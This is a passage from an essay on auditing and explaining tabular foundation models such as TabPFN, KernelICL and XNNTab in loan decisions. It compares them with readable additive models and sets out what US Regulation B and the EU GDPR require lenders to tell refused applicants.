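None of these tests would reveal a mistake in the past loans. Suppose borrower A, who resembles the applicant, repaid a loan that the bank recorded as a default. Correcting the label lowers the applicant's risk to 0.33, and she gets the loan. The auditor could find A without looking inside the model by flipping each of the 1,000 labels in turn and rerunning the model each time. This is feasible for one disputed refusal, but not for every applicant or for a much larger context.

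Internal analysis can shorten the search. The auditor reads the attention weights from the applicant to past borrowers at layer 9, where TabPFN v2 behaves roughly like a weighted vote, and flips the labels of only the 20 borrowers with the largest weights. Biloš and colleagues report that the largest weight at this layer averages 0.925, so the list of important borrowers could be very short. A borrower who isn't on the list could still matter, because the borrowers' rows also affect one another in earlier layers.

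The auditor can then find out how A's label affects the prediction, which no black-box test can show. The auditor repeats the original run, replacing only what the applicant's row receives from A at layer 9 with the values from the run with the corrected label. If the risk falls to 0.33, the label's whole effect passes through this vote. If it stays at 0.38, the label affects the prediction in another way, perhaps by changing the vectors of other borrowers.

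The auditor could also look for the attention heads that combine balance with time in the job. In the experiments on TabPFN-2.5, single heads had small effects that varied between tasks, so the auditor might find nothing clear. The queries have already measured the combination for this applicant, so finding the heads would be useful mainly if it let the auditor predict the model's behaviour for applicants nobody had tested.

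Black-box tests would therefore have been enough to find the columns, the model's response and the wrong label. Internal analysis made the label less work to find and traced its effect through the model. It would be more useful if the bank had 100,000 past loans and wanted to check the labels behind all its refusals.

### Models with the explanation built in

Some researchers build the internal explanation into the model, so that nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning*, do this for rows. Their KernelICL replaces the final network of TabICL with a weighted average of the context labels:

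$$\hat y(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{K(h(x), h(x_i))}{\sum_j K(h(x), h(x_j))}.$$

Here *h* is a row's hidden vector and *K* measures similarity. One version uses exp(−γ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)‖²), which falls as the distance between the vectors grows, and another gives equal weight to the *k* nearest rows. TabICL normally treats context and query rows differently, so two identical borrowers could have different vectors if one were in the context and the other in the query. KernelICL therefore processes the context rows a second time as if they were query rows, which makes the distances between context and query vectors meaningful. Miftachov and colleagues then retrained the network on artificial tables.

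Over 55 tables with two classes, the three versions of KernelICL had average accuracies between 82.79% and 82.88%. The same network with an ordinary readout, retrained in the same way, had 82.91%. However, the most accurate settings spread the weight over many rows. Miftachov and colleagues measure this spread by perplexity, exp(−Σ*w*<sub>i</sub> log *w*<sub>i</sub>), which equals 5 if five rows share the weight equally. Perplexity averaged between 12% and 29% of the number of context rows. For 1,000 past loans, that would mean 120 to 290 borrowers, too many for a person to read through. With only the five nearest rows, which a person could read, accuracy fell by about a point and a half to 81.28%, slightly below the 81.47% of CatBoost with default settings.

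The evidence that people can use these explanations comes from one worked example, in which KernelICL wrongly predicted diabetes for a 67-year-old with high glucose. Miftachov and colleagues say a practitioner would notice that the patients the model treated as similar were much younger, and could overrule the prediction. But the three patients they list were 66, 39 and 55, so the first was almost the same age. Like the readout of TabPFN-3, KernelICL shows which rows counted as similar but not why.

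In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) build a model whose predictions can be explained in terms of the table's columns. They train an ordinary neural network, then train a sparse autoencoder on its last hidden layer. The autoencoder's decoder and the network's final layer are both linear, so multiplying them together makes the prediction, before its conversion to probabilities, a weighted sum of the autoencoder's entries. A rule-learning program names an entry by looking for a short description of the training rows that activate it most, such as people under 20.5 who work at most 24.5 hours a week.

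On German Credit, XNNTab had a macro F1 score of 0.700 (an average over the classes that balances missed cases against false alarms). The plain network scored 0.693, XGBoost 0.716 and logistic regression 0.701. A bank with this table could therefore get about the same score from a logistic regression. On the other six tables, XNNTab did better than logistic regression, usually by a lot.

XNNTab is also hard to read on German Credit. An average prediction uses 19 entries, whose rules average 2.9 conditions each, so a reader faces about 55 conditions for one applicant. The rules describe the entries only approximately. In the examples Elhadri and colleagues give for an income dataset, the rules cover between 24% and 82% of the rows they should describe, and some entries have no rule. The weighted sum is exact, but a reader who replaces the entries with their rules is again reading a post hoc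 explanation. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and they don't test whether people understand the model.

### Models that are readable by design

An additive model avoids the problem of naming hidden entries because it uses the columns themselves:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k).$$

The bank can plot each *f*<sub>j</sub> as a curve and each *f*<sub>jk</sub> as a two-way chart. For a classifier, the sum is usually on the log-odds scale. To see how a higher balance would change the applicant's score, an analyst reads the curve for balance and the few charts that include it. An explainable boosting machine uses boosted trees to learn these curves and charts.

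*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares a readable model with nine others at identifying people who had had a heart attack, using data from 442,067 people in a US health survey. Without two columns that mostly recorded the consequences of heart disease, the readable model had an AUC of 0.843, against 0.844 for TabICL and CatBoost and 0.840 for TabPFN v2. It scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 19 minutes.

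Bin Tareaf and colleagues also used the readable model to test post hoc scores, because its importances are known exactly. They compared each method's ranking of the columns with the model's own using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Kernel SHAP reached 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed near 0.63, and only about six of its top ten columns were correct. Some of Kernel SHAP's remaining disagreement may come from a difference in definition, since SHAP values split the effect of an interaction among the columns involved.

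The readable model also made it easier to trace an unfairness. At one threshold, it detected 75% of past heart attacks in women and 89% in men. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the gap by only two thirds, because other columns acted as proxies for sex. Editing the terms and then adjusting the baseline for each group nearly closed the gap. But separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, without requiring access to the model's workings.

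In her well-known 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to a model, because a completely faithful explanation could replace the model. She also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, especially on tables with meaningful columns. She therefore recommends that people making important decisions look for an accurate readable model before settling for an explained black box.

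The survey results support her, but they come from one kind of data. In the credit comparison by Baesens and colleagues, TabPFN-3 did slightly better than the tuned tree ensembles. A bank might reasonably want that gain, but it should first measure how much accuracy a readable model would lose on its own loans. Correlated columns also cause problems in readable models. If the two columns in 10*x*<sub>1</sub> − 9*x*<sub>2</sub> are copies of the same income, the large weights would mislead an applicant about how much her income matters.

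### What a refused applicant is owed

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses a consumer credit to send her a written notice. The notice must give specific reasons or tell her that she can request them within 60 days, according to the rule as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* Under the full text, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes, the lender must name the principal reasons and can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. If a credit score contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to that score, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *top federal reserve compliance violations in 2022*. The duty to notify seems to remain in force in 2026, because CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, an unofficial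 copy checked on 24 August, still lists the sample refusal notices.

The CFPB's official commentary says that the reasons a lender gives for denying credit must be factors the system actually scored, but the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. One method it accepts is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. For an additive score, marginal SHAP values are exactly these differences from the average. Conditional SHAP values are riskier because they can assign importance to a column the model never used.

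The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires more, giving people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In the Austrian case about the €10 phone contract (C-203/22), Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer that certain data about her had equal weight. According to the judgment on BAILII, a free database of court rulings, the information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted her to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the explanation.

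The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that a customer was entitled to all relevant information about the procedure and principles applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. The Court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which is best found by querying the model directly. SHAP values alone would be a poor answer because they don't reliably show this. A diagram of attention heads would be worse, since the Court considers even the algorithm itself insufficient if the customer can't understand it. An additive model could meet the requirement with a few curves and the customer's position on each.

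Explanations by row also contain other people's data, so a bank using KernelICL couldn't safely send an applicant the files of five past borrowers. The Court of Justice of the European Union says that if a company believes its explanation contains trade secrets or protected data about third parties, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The bank could therefore give the list of influential borrowers to a regulator, who could check the borrowers' labels.

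Neither set of rules clearly covers the error in the invented audit. A US notice could truthfully give "low account balance" as a reason, and an EU explanation could correctly state that €2,000 in the account would have changed the decision. The applicant would still have no way to discover that the bank refused her because of a mistake in borrower A's record.
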